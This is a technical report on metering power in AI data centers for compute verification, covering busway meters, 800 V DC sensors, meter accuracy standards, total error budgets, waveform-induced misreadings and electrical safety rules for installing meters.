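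An end-feed meter measures all the power drawn from the busway, including by newly added plug-in boxes. Meters in the plug-in boxes show which rack uses the power but miss any box without a meter, so it's best to have both. Starline specifies 0.5 percent accuracy for voltage and current, and class 0.5 for power and energy under ANSI C12.20, a US standard for electricity meters. On a 1.04 MW row, 0.5 percent is 5 kW. The end-feed reading and the sum of the eight rack readings could differ by about 10 kW from measurement error alone, while an undeclared 130 kW rack would be obvious. A planner should ask whether the stated class includes the CTs or only the meter.

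The brochure describes the values as real-time but gives no reporting rate, and the rate also depends on the network. Starline's meters use protocols such as Modbus, in which a central computer reads the meters one at a time. If each reading takes 30 milliseconds and 40 meters share one line, each meter is read only once every 1.2 seconds. The training tracker needs at least two readings a second. The verifier could put the end-feed meter on its own line and read it ten times a second, if the meter updates that often.

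### Adding meters to a busway in service

Starline offers three ways to add meters to an existing busway. For an end feed, it supplies a new metal lid with the meter attached. If the end-feed box already contains CTs, technicians can calibrate the new meter to match them, so the feed cables can stay on their terminals. For a plug-in box, a small enclosure containing the meter mounts on the outside. Operators can also send boxes back to the factory in batches, and they return with meters, new serial numbers and test records.

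Most of this work requires a shutdown of some kind. Siemens' *SENTRON 3/6 Bus Plug with Optional SEM3 Package*, the manual for a metered plug-in box, instructs electricians to de-energize the busway system before working inside it. A factory upgrade requires only the box, but the racks it feeds can't draw power through it during the upgrade.

Starline's least disruptive option is a meter with a plug on one end and a socket on the other, which connects in line with the whip and handles up to 63 A on a three-phase circuit. *800 VDC Architecture*, an NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes an earlier generation of racks that draw up to 145 kW through eight 60 A whips, any six of which can power the rack. So a technician could probably add a meter to each whip, one at a time, while the rack kept running. NVIDIA's current design uses 100 A whips, which are too large for these meters.

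### Relying on sensors the operator owns

The operator chose these meters, knows their passwords and runs the network that carries their readings. Starline (2025) supplies a configuration tool that finds the meters on a network and updates the settings on many of them at once. A dishonest operator could use the same kind of access to make every meter read 5 percent low. With 70 MW of racks, that would hide 3.5 MW, enough for about 1,400 Rubin GPUs. Comparing the rack meters with the row meters wouldn't reveal it, because they would all be wrong by the same percentage.

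The verifier should therefore inspect the meters before anyone installs them. If a site needs 550, the operator could order 600 and let the verifier take away 50 at random to test.

After installation, the verifier needs to check some of the meters' readings against a sensor of its own. Suppose the site has 550 racks of 130 kW, with one meter each, and the operator wants to hide 1 MW by making some meters read 10 percent low. Each altered meter hides 13 kW, so the operator has to alter 77 of them, or 14 percent. If the verifier checks 20 racks at random, the chance of missing every altered meter is about 0.86²⁰, or 5 percent.

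Random checks work less well when a few meters are falsified by a large amount. Eight meters that read zero would also hide 1 MW, and 20 checks would find one of them only about a quarter of the time. But an inspector walking along the row might notice a hot, noisy rack with a reading of zero, and a trusted end-feed meter would show the missing power.

The comparison sensor's error also limits how small a discrepancy the verifier can catch. If the sensor is a Rogowski coil with an error of 3 percent, the operator can make every meter read 2 percent low and pass every check, whatever the meters' rated accuracy class. A good split-core CT would be a better choice, and an inspector could carry one set from rack to rack to cover the whole site.

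The operator could still change the settings after the inspector leaves. Starline's meters can send data over a serial line and Ethernet at the same time, so the verifier could connect a sealed recorder to the serial port and leave Ethernet to the operator. This would protect the readings on their way to the verifier, but an altered setting would corrupt both outputs.

It seems safer for the verifier to use only the operator's CTs and connect its own meter to them. A CT has no software, so falsifying its output means physically altering it or its wiring. One comparison would reveal an existing alteration, and seals could guard against later ones. The verifier would not have to disconnect the feed cables and would control all the equipment that calculates or stores readings.

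### The move to 800-volt direct current

These busways carry alternating current, but the newest AI racks need so much power that the industry has begun to distribute direct current at 800 V. Today's racks distribute DC at about 54 V. A 1 MW rack would need 18,500 A at that voltage but 1,250 A at 800 V. NVIDIA calculates that an 800 V DC busway can carry 85 percent more power than a 415 V AC one with conductors of the same size.

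Huntington and Tu still describe AC as the default and expect AC and DC systems to coexist. They set out several designs, which differ in where the AC becomes DC.

| Design | Where 800 V DC begins | Status | DC circuit to meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC to the rack | Nowhere; the rack converts AC to 54 V DC | Default today | The 54 V bars inside the rack |
| Power rack | In a rack beside the computers | Production planned from the third quarter of 2026 | Cables of 125 A, or 100 kW each |
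| Row power center | At the end of the row | Expected from the third quarter of 2027 | A busway of 1,250 A, or 1 MW |
| DC power block | Outside the data hall | In development for new buildings | Main bars of up to 6,000 A, or 4.8 MW |

NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* reports that more than 80 companies are building equipment to a specification NVIDIA developed with Google and Microsoft. The schedule for racks that carry 800 V to the computing trays is less certain. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp*, reports a forecast by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that large-scale deployment could slip beyond 2028. SemiAnalysis also expected a delay to Kyber, the NVIDIA rack designed for this system, but NVIDIA denied the delay, according to Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber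 rack timeline*.

A few facilities already use 800 V. NAND Research, an analyst firm, lists Foxconn's 40 MW Kaohsiung-1 data center in Taiwan as operating at that voltage. In November 2026 the Chinese company Envision announced that its campus at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, was running AI workloads on a system that converts 10,000 V AC directly to 800 V DC. Envision plans 3 GW there, but EconoTimes' *Envision Activates 800 V DC System for AI Workloads in China* (2026) reports that the company has not disclosed how much is operating and that work on the first phase was still under way in late October.

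A verifier in 2027 will therefore mostly meter AC. The exceptions are likely to be among the newest and largest sites, which would matter most under an agreement. Even at those sites, a verifier who needs only a building's energy use can put ordinary CTs on the AC side of the converter.

The AC side is a poor place to look for training, however. Each power supply in NVIDIA's power rack delivers 18.3 kW and stores 1,200 joules to smooth the current it draws. If the load drops by 30 percent once a second, the supply needs at most 1,370 joules to make its AC input completely flat:

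energy = 0.3 × 18,300 W × d × (1 − d) × 1 s

where d is the fraction of each second that the drop lasts. The worst case is d = 0.5. The stored energy could therefore remove most of the cadence if all of it were usable, so the verifier's sensor should go on the 800 V cables to the computers. Even that may not be close enough to the chips, because Huntington and Tu also expect to put storage inside the computing racks.

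Metering on the DC side would also take fewer sensors. The first power rack has twelve AC whips with three phase conductors each, so metering them takes 36 sensors. The rack can deliver 660 kW, which requires at least seven DC cables with one current sensor each.

### A small constant error at 800 volts

DC power is simply voltage times current, with no power factor or phase displacement to worry about. For a 1 MW rack at 800 V, the current is

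I = 1,000,000 W / 800 V = 1,250 A

An error of 1 percent is 12.5 A, or 10 kW. Over a thirty-day month, that adds up to 7.2 megawatt-hours.

DC sensors are especially prone to offset, a constant error that remains even when no current flows. An AC meter calculates power by multiplying current by a voltage that is positive half the time and negative the other half, so the error from a small current offset averages out to zero. A DC voltage never changes sign, so the full error stays in the power reading.

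An offset stays the same as the load falls, so its share of the reading grows. An offset of 12.5 A is 1 percent of the reading at 1 MW, 2 percent at 500 kW and 10 percent at 100 kW. If the offset is negative, the reading is 10 kW too low whether the rack is busy or idle.

The verifier can check for this offset by reading the sensor when the current is known to be zero. NVIDIA's design makes this fairly easy, because a switch cuts the power before a cable can be unplugged from a rack. A clamp-on sensor can also be checked without interrupting the load. The inspector takes a reading, turns the sensor around and takes another. This reverses the sign of the measured current but not of the offset, so half the difference between the readings is the true current, as long as the load stays steady.

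### Sensors that can read direct current

CTs and Rogowski coils can't do this job because they respond only to changing currents. Four other types can.

A shunt is a resistor with a very low, accurately known resistance, placed in the path of the current. The meter reads the voltage across it and divides by the resistance. A shunt that gives 50 millivolts at 1,250 A has a resistance of 40 millionths of an ohm and turns 62.5 W into heat. Its offset is small, since a stray 10 microvolts would shift the reading by only 0.25 A. But electricians have to cut the circuit to insert it, and the meter's electronics must tolerate connection to a conductor that may be at 800 V.

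Using a length of the existing copper bar as a shunt would avoid cutting the bar, but the meter would need to correct for the bar's temperature. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4 percent per degree Celsius, so if the bar warmed by 30 °C, the uncorrected reading would be 12 percent high.

A Hall-effect sensor has a magnetic core around the conductor, with a small semiconductor chip in a gap in the core. A current runs through the chip, and the magnetic field pushes its charges to one side, which creates a voltage proportional to the field. In the gap, the field is approximately

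B = μ₀ × I / g

where g is the width of the gap. At 1,250 A and a gap of 5 mm, that is 0.31 tesla. The chip's output drifts with temperature, and the core can remain slightly magnetized after a large current, so offset is the usual weakness. Better versions add a winding that cancels the field, and they measure the current needed to do so. The chip then only has to detect zero.

A fluxgate sensor also cancels the field with a winding, but it uses a saturating core instead of a Hall chip to detect when the field reaches zero, which gives it a much lower offset. Laboratories use closed-ring fluxgate sensors as references, and manufacturers also make versions that open.

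In a fiber-optic sensor, light travels through a glass fiber wound around the conductor, and the magnetic field rotates the light's polarization by an angle

θ = V × N × I

V is a constant of the glass and N is the number of turns. In ordinary fiber the angle is about a millionth of a radian per ampere per turn, so 1,250 A through twenty turns rotates the light by only about 1.4°. Aluminum smelters use these sensors for currents of hundreds of thousands of amperes. They would probably be an expensive choice for a single rack.

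The errors below are rough figures for commercial sensors. A planner should replace them with the manufacturer's specification and a calibration certificate.

| Sensor | Typical error | 1,250 A equivalent | Can it go on without cutting the conductor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunt | 0.1–0.5% | 1–6 A | No |
| Hall-effect, basic | 1–2% | 12–25 A | Yes, with a core that opens |
| Hall-effect, field-canceling | 0.3–1% | 4–12 A | Some models |
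| Fluxgate, closed ring | below 0.1% | below 1.3 A | No |
| Fluxgate, opening | 0.3–1% | 4–12 A | Yes |
| Fiber-optic | 0.1–1% | 1–12 A | Yes; the fiber wraps around |

A clamp-on sensor must surround one of the two conductors but not both. They carry the same current in opposite directions, so a clamp around a whole whip or busway reads zero. The installer usually has to open a box to reach a single conductor, and the sensor may still pick up some of the other conductor's field.

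Operators will install DC current sensors for their own fault protection. As TE Connectivity's *Sensors In Behind-The-Meter Power Systems* explains, DC fault currents rise faster than AC ones and DC arcs don't go out by themselves, so protection equipment needs fast sensors. Detecting a short circuit doesn't require 1 percent accuracy, so a verifier shouldn't assume these sensors have it. NVIDIA's plan for the 800 V busway includes built-in power metering, which would raise the same questions of trust as metering built into AC busways.

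### Standards for DC energy meters

Some existing products don't reach 800 V. Starline's DC busway meter, for example, handles end feeds of up to 800 A, but only at voltages up to 400 V. Billing standards for DC are also newer than those for AC. The main international one, IEC 62053-41 (IEC, 2021), sets out accuracy classes 0.5 and 1 for DC meters up to 1,500 V and lists server farms among their uses. The United States has a separate standard, ANSI C12.32.

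The IEC standard covers only two-wire networks with one wire connected to earth. Huntington and Tu are still weighing four ways to earth an 800 V system. Connecting the return wire solidly to earth fits the standard, and connecting it through a resistor is a borderline case. Earthing the midpoint between the two wires through resistors does not fit, nor does leaving both wires unconnected to earth.

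The standard also excludes portable meters, and it covers a meter with a separate low-power sensor only if the manufacturer tests them together. A verifier who buys a clamp-on Hall sensor and connects it to a DC meter therefore can't rely on the meter's class. Even a meter that qualifies has passed only a type test, which checks the design rather than the individual unit. The standard also has no requirements for preventing or detecting tampering. An agreement that covered 800 V sites would need its own calibration procedure and rules for protecting the meters.

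## Inline revenue-grade meters and the total error of a metering chain

The accuracy class printed on a revenue-grade meter usually covers only the meter. On a large feeder, the meter measures scaled-down copies of the current and voltage, and the devices that produce them can add more error than the meter does. A planner comparing an inline installation with a clamp-on one has to combine the errors of every device in the chain.

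### Two ways to build a meter into a circuit

On a small circuit, electricians can cut the conductors and run them through the meter, which then carries the full load current. The American code for these meters, NEMA's *ANSI C12.1-2022* (2022), sorts them into current classes up to 320 A. At 415 V and a power factor of 0.99, 320 A delivers 228 kW. One such meter could handle a 130 kW rack that draws 180 A, but not a row of eight such racks.

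A larger circuit needs closed-core CTs. Accuenergy's catalog page *Split-Core Current Transformers*, which also covers closed cores, lists models for up to 4,000 A in IEC classes 0.2, 0.5S and 0.5. The meter carries only the CTs' output of a few amperes, so the same meter model can serve a 400 A or a 4,000 A circuit.

The meter can connect directly to a 415 V feeder to measure its voltage, since American billing meters commonly accept 120 to 480 V and the IEC standards extend to 1,000 V. On a 13,800 V cable, a voltage transformer must first step the voltage down, typically by 120 to 1, which gives 115 V. The transformer, like a CT, has a ratio error and a phase displacement.

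Meters that carry the full current have an extra source of error because the current heats them. NEMA's *ANSI C12.20-1997* (1997), an early edition of the US accuracy standard, let the reading of a class 0.2 meter change by up to 0.4 percent after an hour at 320 A. For a CT-fed meter rated at 20 A, the limit was 0.2 percent.

### What "revenue-grade" covers

In the United States, "revenue-grade" usually refers to ANSI C12.20. The standard's committee merged it into C12.1 in 2022, but manufacturers still quote the old number. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, meters of classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 are accurate to within 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% at full load.

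Other conditions have their own allowances. Under the 1997 edition, a class 0.2 meter could deviate by 0.4 percent at the smallest test current, plus 0.1 percent if the voltage was 10 percent off and 0.1 percent if the frequency was 2 percent off. These deviations were relative to the meter's own reading under reference conditions. A meter could therefore pass these tests and still consistently read slightly high, so the verifier needs the individual meter's calibration certificate as well as its accuracy class.

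The IEC has separate standards for the two inline forms. Its most accurate classes, 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S, apply only to CT-fed meters. A chart from the Dutch testing company NMi (2021) lists meters that carry the full current under a different part of the series, whose most accurate class is 0.5 in the latest edition. A planner who wants IEC class 0.2 therefore has to use CTs even on a small circuit.

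Like the IEC's standard for DC meters, its standard for CT-fed meters, IEC 62053-22, covers only type tests, does not cover tampering, and accepts a low-power sensor only if the manufacturer tests it with the meter (SIST, 2021). It also excludes systems made of several devices in different places, so a meter wired to clamp-on sensors across a switchroom is outside the standard even if it is labeled class 0.2S.

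The meter's accuracy class also doesn't cover the choice of CT. IEC (2003) noted in the previous edition that only CTs of classes 0.2S and 0.5S were accurate enough for these meters. An installer could connect a class 0.2S meter to 3 percent sensors, and the meter's label would still be correct.

In the European Union, the Measuring Instruments Directive governs billing meters for homes, shops and light industry. The related standard EN 50470-3 has accuracy classes A, B and C, which correspond roughly to 2, 1 and 0.5 percent. According to BSI's *Electricity metering equipment*, power monitors built to a different standard are not meant for billing unless they also meet the billing standards. Many meters inside data centers are power monitors of this kind.

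Eaton, a power equipment maker, explains in *What is metering accuracy?* that a meter described only by an accuracy percentage, or by a phrase such as "revenue metering accurate", generally does not fully comply with the ANSI standard. Such a meter may perform well under some conditions without having passed the full set of tests.

A verifier doesn't need a legally approved meter because it isn't billing anyone, but approval is useful evidence that an independent laboratory has tested the design. If the laboratory or the approving agency belongs to the state under inspection, the verifier should also have the meter tested elsewhere.

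### Adding up the errors

For small errors, the percentage error in the measured power is approximately the sum of the separate errors:

error in power ≈ ε_I + ε_V + ε_M + δ × tan φ

ε_I is the current sensor's ratio error, ε_V is the error in the voltage, and ε_M is the meter's own error. δ is the phase displacement in radians, and φ is the angle between the voltage and the current, so the power factor is cos φ.

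At a power factor of 0.99, tan φ is 0.14, so a phase displacement of 0.5°, or 0.0087 radians, adds 0.12 percent to the error in measured power. At a power factor of 0.95, the same displacement would add 0.29 percent.

Suppose a split-core sensor has a ratio error of up to 0.75 percent and a phase displacement of up to 0.5°, the voltage is uncertain by 0.3 percent, and the meter is class 0.2. If every error were at its limit in the same direction, the total would be

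0.75 + 0.12 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.37%

This is unlikely if the errors are independent. Engineers usually combine independent errors in quadrature, which means adding their squares and taking the square root:

√(0.75² + 0.12² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.84%

The table applies both methods to five chains. The closed-core CT is IEEE class 0.3, whose limit already includes the effect of phase displacement. The Rogowski coil row includes 1 percent error for the coil and another 1 percent for its position.

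| Current sensor | Sensor error | Phase | Voltage | Meter | In quadrature | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-core CT, class 0.3 | 0.3% | included | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.47% | 0.80% |
| Split-core CT, IEC class 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.12% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.63% | 1.12% |
| Split-core CT, ±0.75% | 0.75% | 0.12% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.84% | 1.37% |
| Flexible Rogowski coil | 1% + 1% | negligible | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.46% | 2.5% |
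| Split-core CT, ±3% | 3% | included | 0.3% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 3.5% |

The closed-core chain is nearly twice as accurate as the ±0.75 percent split-core chain, but a better split core narrows the gap. Accuenergy lists split-core CTs in IEC class 0.5 for up to 5,000 A, with openings of up to 5 by 7 inches, so split-core metering of a large feeder need not have a 3 percent error. On a 2.5 MW feeder, the class 0.5 split-core chain would have an uncertainty of 16 kW, compared with 12 kW for the closed-core chain.

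The total error can exceed the quadrature figure. If each error in the ±0.75 percent chain were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the total would exceed 0.84 percent about 7 percent of the time. A verifier who needs to be sure before accusing anyone should use a wider margin or the worst-case error.

The 0.3 percent voltage error is about right for a voltage transformer. On a 415 V feeder, the meter can connect directly, and its accuracy class already covers its voltage input. Without the separate voltage error, the total error falls to 0.36 percent for the closed-core chain and 0.79 percent for the ±0.75 percent split-core chain.

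A better meter barely reduces the total error of a clamp-on chain. The split core's ratio error contributes 80 percent of the sum of squares, so replacing the class 0.2 meter with a class 0.1 one only lowers the total from 0.84 to 0.82 percent. Calibrating the sensor helps much more. If a calibration reduced the uncertainty in its ratio to 0.1 percent and nobody reopened the sensor afterwards, the chain's total error would fall to 0.39 percent, lower than that of the uncalibrated closed-core chain.

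The closed core's advantage also shrinks at low load. At a fifth of its rated current, a class 0.3 CT may be off by 0.6 percent, which raises the chain's total error to 0.70 percent. The split core stays within ±0.75 percent down to 1 percent of its rated current, so its chain's total stays at 0.84 percent. For a site that expects long idle periods, a class 0.15S closed-core CT would be a better choice because it would keep the total at about 0.39 percent.

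None of these figures allow for wiring mistakes. If an installer fits one of the three CTs backwards on a balanced circuit, the meter subtracts that phase instead of adding it and shows a third of the true power. Errors that large are easy to spot, but using the wrong type of meter can cause smaller ones. Under Blondel's theorem (1893), a correct measurement needs one measuring element fewer than the number of wires, so a circuit with three phases and a neutral needs three. Some meters use only two and assume that the three voltages are balanced. If the third phase's voltage were 1 percent higher than that assumption implies, the meter would read about 0.33 percent low.

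### One feeder and forty feeders

Only the independent errors cancel when a verifier adds up many meters. If N equal circuits each have an independent error e and all of them share an error s, the error in their total is

√(s² + e² / N)

If forty 2.5 MW circuits leave the same 13,800 V switchboard and all forty meters take their voltage from the same transformer, that transformer's 0.3 percent error affects every reading equally. With closed-core CTs, the remaining errors are 0.36 percent per circuit, but they partly cancel when the readings are added, leaving 0.06 percent of the total. The combined uncertainty of the total is 0.31 percent, or 305 kW.

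With ±0.75 percent split-core CTs, the remaining errors are 0.79 percent per circuit, or 0.12 percent across forty circuits. The uncertainty in the site's total power is 0.32 percent, or 325 kW out of 100 MW. The better sensors would reduce that uncertainty by only 20 kW.

This depends on the split-core errors being independent, which they may not be. The magnetizing current shifts every CT's output in the same direction, and a manufacturer that corrects for it probably applies the same correction to a whole batch. If all the sensors had the same ratio error of 0.75 percent, the total would be uncertain by 0.81 percent, or 810 kW. Testing a few sensors from the batch against a good reference would show how much of the error they share. That seems a better use of money than buying closed-core CTs for every feeder, at least for a verifier who only needs the total.

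### Approved meters that misread badly

All of these calculations assume that the current is close to a sine wave. In 2015, researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands found that some household meters were badly inaccurate when it wasn't. The university's announcement reported readings up to 582 percent higher than actual consumption, and Frank Leferink, who led the work, estimated that at least 750,000 Dutch households had potentially inaccurate meters.

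The team had connected the meters to ordinary loads from a hardware store. The worst load was a dimmer combined with energy-saving and LED lamps that weren't designed for dimming. This type of dimmer holds the current at zero for part of each half-cycle and then switches it on suddenly, which produces short, steep pulses.

Critics objected that the combination was artificial, so van den Brom, van Leeuwen and colleagues recorded currents at real sites, including an electric vehicle charger, a solar installation, a livestock farm and an ice cream parlor (*EMC Testing of Electricity Meters Using Real-World and Artificial Current Waveforms*, 2021). They replayed these waveforms through 16 meters from six European countries, using a reference system accurate to 0.2 percent. Some meters were still wrong by several hundred percent, and others gave no pulse for half an hour, an error of −100 percent.

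The errors were largest on small loads, reaching 2,500 percent on a load of about 29 W. Household appliances tested alone caused larger errors than the recordings from whole sites, where smoother loads diluted the pulses. The features that increased the errors most were a high peak current, a rapid rate of change, and a high crest factor (the peak divided by the root-mean-square value).

Meters with Rogowski coils were among the most sensitive, though some had no serious errors and some meters with other sensors did. Hartman and van den Brom (2023), who with colleagues have tested more than 70 meters, traced the coil meters' problem to the electronics that process the coil's signal. A steep edge in the current makes the coil produce a brief, very high voltage. This voltage exceeds the range of the meter's input, which cuts off the top, so integrating the signal gives the wrong waveform.

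A steep rise in current makes the meter read low if it comes before the voltage peak and high if it comes after. Steep falls have the opposite effect. Hartman and van den Brom describe a household that used about 250 W until someone installed a remote-controlled switch with a built-in dimmer. The meter then showed negative consumption, although the house had no way of generating power.

American tests found smaller errors. *A NIST Testbed for Examining the Accuracy of Smart Meters* (Steiner, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of eight meters at crest factors of up to about 10. Two meters from the same manufacturer had errors near 4 percent, and three showed no change beyond their normal variation of 0.07 percent.

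### How the standards changed

The meters that misread had all passed inspection under the EU's directive, according to *Electromagnetic Interference on Static Electricity Meters* from EURAMET, the association of Europe's national measurement institutes. EURAMET ran a research project from 2018 to 2021 to develop better tests. Dutch rules now require new meters to work correctly on all the test waveforms, according to Hartman and van den Brom. BSI, the British standards body, describes a planned European amendment that adds one waveform from the project.

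The 2020 edition of IEC 62053-22 added a test for disturbances between 2 and 150 kHz, but van den Brom and colleagues found very large errors in meters that had passed a test of that kind. The American code instead tests meters with six distorted waveforms, including a dimmer-like one and a pulse. A verifier buying a meter should ask for results on the steep waveforms, whichever standard the meter follows.

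### What AI servers draw

These experiments used loads from homes and small businesses, and there seem to be no published tests of billing meters on AI racks. Server power supplies have power factor correction circuits that make the current they draw follow the shape of the voltage, so at normal load the current is close to a sine wave.

A rough calculation shows how different this is from a dimmer. Hartman and van den Brom show a test pulse that rises to 6 A in 16 microseconds, or 0.375 A per microsecond. A 50 Hz sine wave with the same peak never changes faster than 0.0019 A per microsecond, about 200 times slower. A sine wave also has a crest factor of 1.4, well below the 10 that Steiner and colleagues reached.

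The errors of several hundred percent therefore probably don't occur on a feeder that supplies only AI servers. At full load, harmonics should add much less error than the current sensor does. The error from harmonics is less certain when servers are idle, because power factor correction works less well at light load, but it then applies to fewer kilowatts.

Metering errors are more likely in the cooling plant. Van den Brom and colleagues based their artificial tests on a waveform from a speed-controlled water pump, and data centers have many adjustable-speed pumps and fans. Industrial drives don't chop the current as abruptly as a household dimmer, but they can draw it in pulses. A verifier who meters the cooling separately and subtracts it from the site total should compare at least one of the cooling meters with a reference instrument while the plant runs.

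Most older tests also did not include load swings like those of training iterations. The 2020 IEC edition has a test for rapid load changes. *Specifics for the new versions of the EN IEC product standards* (2022), from the Italian testing company CESI, describes it as four hours of switching the current on and off for various lengths of time. A meter that adjusts its input range to the size of the current might misread briefly at each change, and these misreadings would add up during training. It makes sense to require this test for any meter on a training feeder.

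An operator could also distort the current on purpose, as happened by accident in the Dutch house. On a big feeder this would require a large load with steep pulses, because the meter's inputs are scaled for thousands of amperes and a small dimmer would barely register. Such a load would be visible in a recording of the waveform, which an inspector could make with an independent sensor during each visit.

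### Using the transformers already in the building

Switchboards for large feeders often already contain closed-core CTs, which supply the operator's own meter or the protection relays. The verifier can connect to these at several places instead of fitting new ones.

The simplest method is to clamp a small split-core sensor around the wire that carries the CT's output. On a 3,500 A feeder with 4,000-to-5 CTs, that wire carries 4.4 A and is thin enough for a sensor with a small opening. Accuenergy lists a hinged model for 5 A circuits with 0.5 percent accuracy. The installer doesn't have to work on the main conductors or open the CT's circuit, which would be dangerous.

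The chain now has two current sensors in series, and both add error. With a class 0.3 CT, a 0.5 percent clamp with half a degree of phase displacement, and the same voltage and meter errors as before, the total error is 0.70 percent. A class 0.5 split core placed directly on the feeder gives a slightly lower total of 0.63 percent, so the main benefit of the two-sensor chain is easier installation.

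Manufacturers design relay CTs to work during short circuits, and the American relay classes allow a ratio error of 3 percent at rated current. The total error of a metering chain with a relay CT would be about 3.1 percent, no better than that of a cheap clamp. The inspector should check the nameplate of any existing CT for its type before planning to use it.

The verifier can avoid the second sensor's error by wiring its own meter into the CT's output circuit, in series with the operator's meter. This keeps the closed-core chain's accuracy of 0.47 percent, as long as the CT can supply both meters. The 2003 edition of the IEC standard limited a meter's current input to 1 volt-ampere, which is 0.04 ohms at 5 A. Two meters and 0.1 ohms of wire add up to 0.18 ohms, just under the 0.2 ohms that a CT marked 0.3 B-0.2 allows. Electricians have to short the CT's output while they make the connection.

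Either way, the verifier has to trust equipment that the operator has controlled for years. Some CTs have several taps, each with its own ratio. If the operator declares a ratio of 3,000 to 5 but the installer wired the 4,000-to-5 tap, the verifier's reading will be 25 percent low. Someone could also connect a resistor across the CT's output wires upstream of the verifier's sensor, diverting part of the signal. The remedy, as with busway CTs, is to compare the CT with an independent sensor and then apply seals. Here the seals have to cover the CT's terminals and every junction up to the verifier's sensor.

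The remaining option is to read the existing billing meter. The US standard requires each meter to have a test output proportional to energy, usually a pulsing light or contact, so the verifier can attach a counter without adding sensor error or working on the power circuit. The meter at the grid connection normally belongs to the utility, which loses money if the meter reads low. The utility therefore has a reason to keep it accurate, unless the same state owns both the utility and the data center. The verifier should ask for the test records of the meter and transformers and, ideally, watch the next calibration.

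Pulses are good for energy totals but may be too slow for recognizing training. Household meters typically give one pulse per watt-hour, according to van den Brom and colleagues. If a CT-fed meter gave one pulse per watt-hour at the reduced current it measures, each pulse on the 2.5 MW feeder would represent 800 watt-hours. The meter would then give only 0.87 pulses a second, too few for the training detector, which needs at least two power readings a second. A meter with many more pulses per watt-hour might be fast enough. Otherwise, the verifier could take the energy total from the billing meter and use a clamp-on sensor to measure the training cadence.

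## Installing a meter: shutdowns and arc flash

A clamp-on sensor can be fitted without cutting a conductor, but fitting one with the power on would be dangerous on most data center feeders. The installer has to open a cabinet containing bare metal at 415 V, reach in among the conductors, and attach the voltage leads that a power meter also needs.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has recorded two accidents on jobs much like a verifier's. In 1990, according to OSHA's *Accident Report Detail*, two electricians were fitting CTs around the bare bars of a live 480 V panelboard. They wore rubber gloves and knelt on insulating blankets. One was joining the two halves of a CT with a screwdriver when it apparently shorted a bar. The arc and explosion burned both electricians over 80 percent of their bodies, and one died.

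In 1997, two plant electricians were adding a power monitor to a live 480 V breaker that supplied a busway. OSHA records that they attached the clamp-on sensors to all three conductors without trouble, but the clips for the voltage leads wouldn't stay on. The electricians began prying apart the strands of each conductor with an uninsulated screwdriver to make room for a wire the clips could grip. On the second conductor, the screwdriver touched the enclosure frame, and the resulting arc put both in the hospital.

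A clamp-on sensor avoids most of the arc flash exposure in a few places. Where separately insulated cables run through an open tray between a transformer and its switchboard, an installer can close a sensor around one without opening a cabinet. In some switchboards, an installer can clamp the sensor around the output wires of the existing CTs in an instrument compartment that has its own door and sits away from the main bars. The operator's meter already has voltage terminals there. Elsewhere, the planner should expect a shutdown. Makers of split-core CTs commonly tell installers to disconnect the supply first, as Siemens does for its metered busway box.

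### When the rules allow live work

The main US workplace safety rule on this, section 1910.333 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Selection and use of work practices*, 2022), requires employers to de-energize live parts before anyone works on or near them. This means switching the circuit off, locking it off and testing that it is dead. The power can stay on only if the employer shows that a shutdown is infeasible because of the equipment's design or operating limits, or that it would create additional hazards, such as stopping life support or disabling emergency alarms.

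Lost production is not a sufficient reason to work on live equipment. Fairchild Semiconductor wanted to add a 225 A breaker to a 480 V panel without stopping the ten chip-making machines the panel supplied. OSHA (2006) replied that a shutdown is feasible if it would "merely alter or interrupt production". A company that trains AI models is in much the same position, because the job can resume from the last saved copy of the model. The rule exists because people get hurt doing live work. In 1988, OSHA recorded the case of an electrician who was burned while adding circuits to a live 480 V panel so that the rest of a plant could keep running.

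OSHA has also applied the rule to a data center. Occupational Health & Safety's *Connecticut Financial Services Firm Cited for Electrical Hazards* (2011) reports that The Hartford, an insurer, had a policy requiring a contractor's electricians to work in live panels for computer equipment. Hartford Business Journal's *Power faux pas stuns The Hartford, Grubb* lists penalties of $7,000 for The Hartford and $34,000 for the contractor. An agreement that required meters but forbade shutdowns would push operators toward the same violation.

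In *Arc Flash Mitigation in the Data Center*, Rafter of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, suggests that some data centers may be approaching "essential" status because they support power grids, air traffic control and financial systems. Rafter expects local authorities to decide this case by case. The argument seems weak for a data hall that only trains models, but stronger for one that serves them to a hospital.

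The rule also allows live work for tests that can only be done on a live circuit. An inspector's brief comparison of the permanent meter with a portable one would probably qualify, but installing the permanent meter would not.

Parts below 50 V to ground are exempt if they add no risk of burns or of explosion from an arc. The exemption doesn't help much inside a rack, where the DC bars run at about 50 V and can carry 2,600 A, enough to melt a dropped tool.

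Most US employers follow NFPA 70E, the National Fire Protection Association's *Standard for Electrical Safety in the Workplace* (current edition 2027), to meet OSHA's requirements. An employer who can justify live work needs a written permit. According to Rafter, the permit includes the reason for leaving the power on, the hazard analysis, the protective equipment and the distances people must keep.

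NFPA (2026) highlights a new requirement for a second person during this work. This person needs emergency training and must stay outside the area where an arc could burn them (Phillips, 2026, *Changes to Article 130*). Another change affects verifiers who connect a meter to CTs already in the building. A CT's output circuit can carry a hazardous current at very low voltage, so a voltage test alone may not show that the circuit is dead (Phillips, 2026, *2027 NFPA 70E Update*). In such cases, the new edition requires a further test, such as checking that no current is flowing.

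An employer has to switch off a busway before an electrician inserts or removes a plug-in box, unless one of the usual exceptions applies, because OSHA (2025) treats this as work near exposed live parts. This applies even to boxes that manufacturers sell as "hot swappable", meaning that an electrician can insert or remove them while the busway is live. OSHA cites the 2021 edition of NFPA 70E, which lists an arc flash as likely during this task whatever the condition of the equipment.

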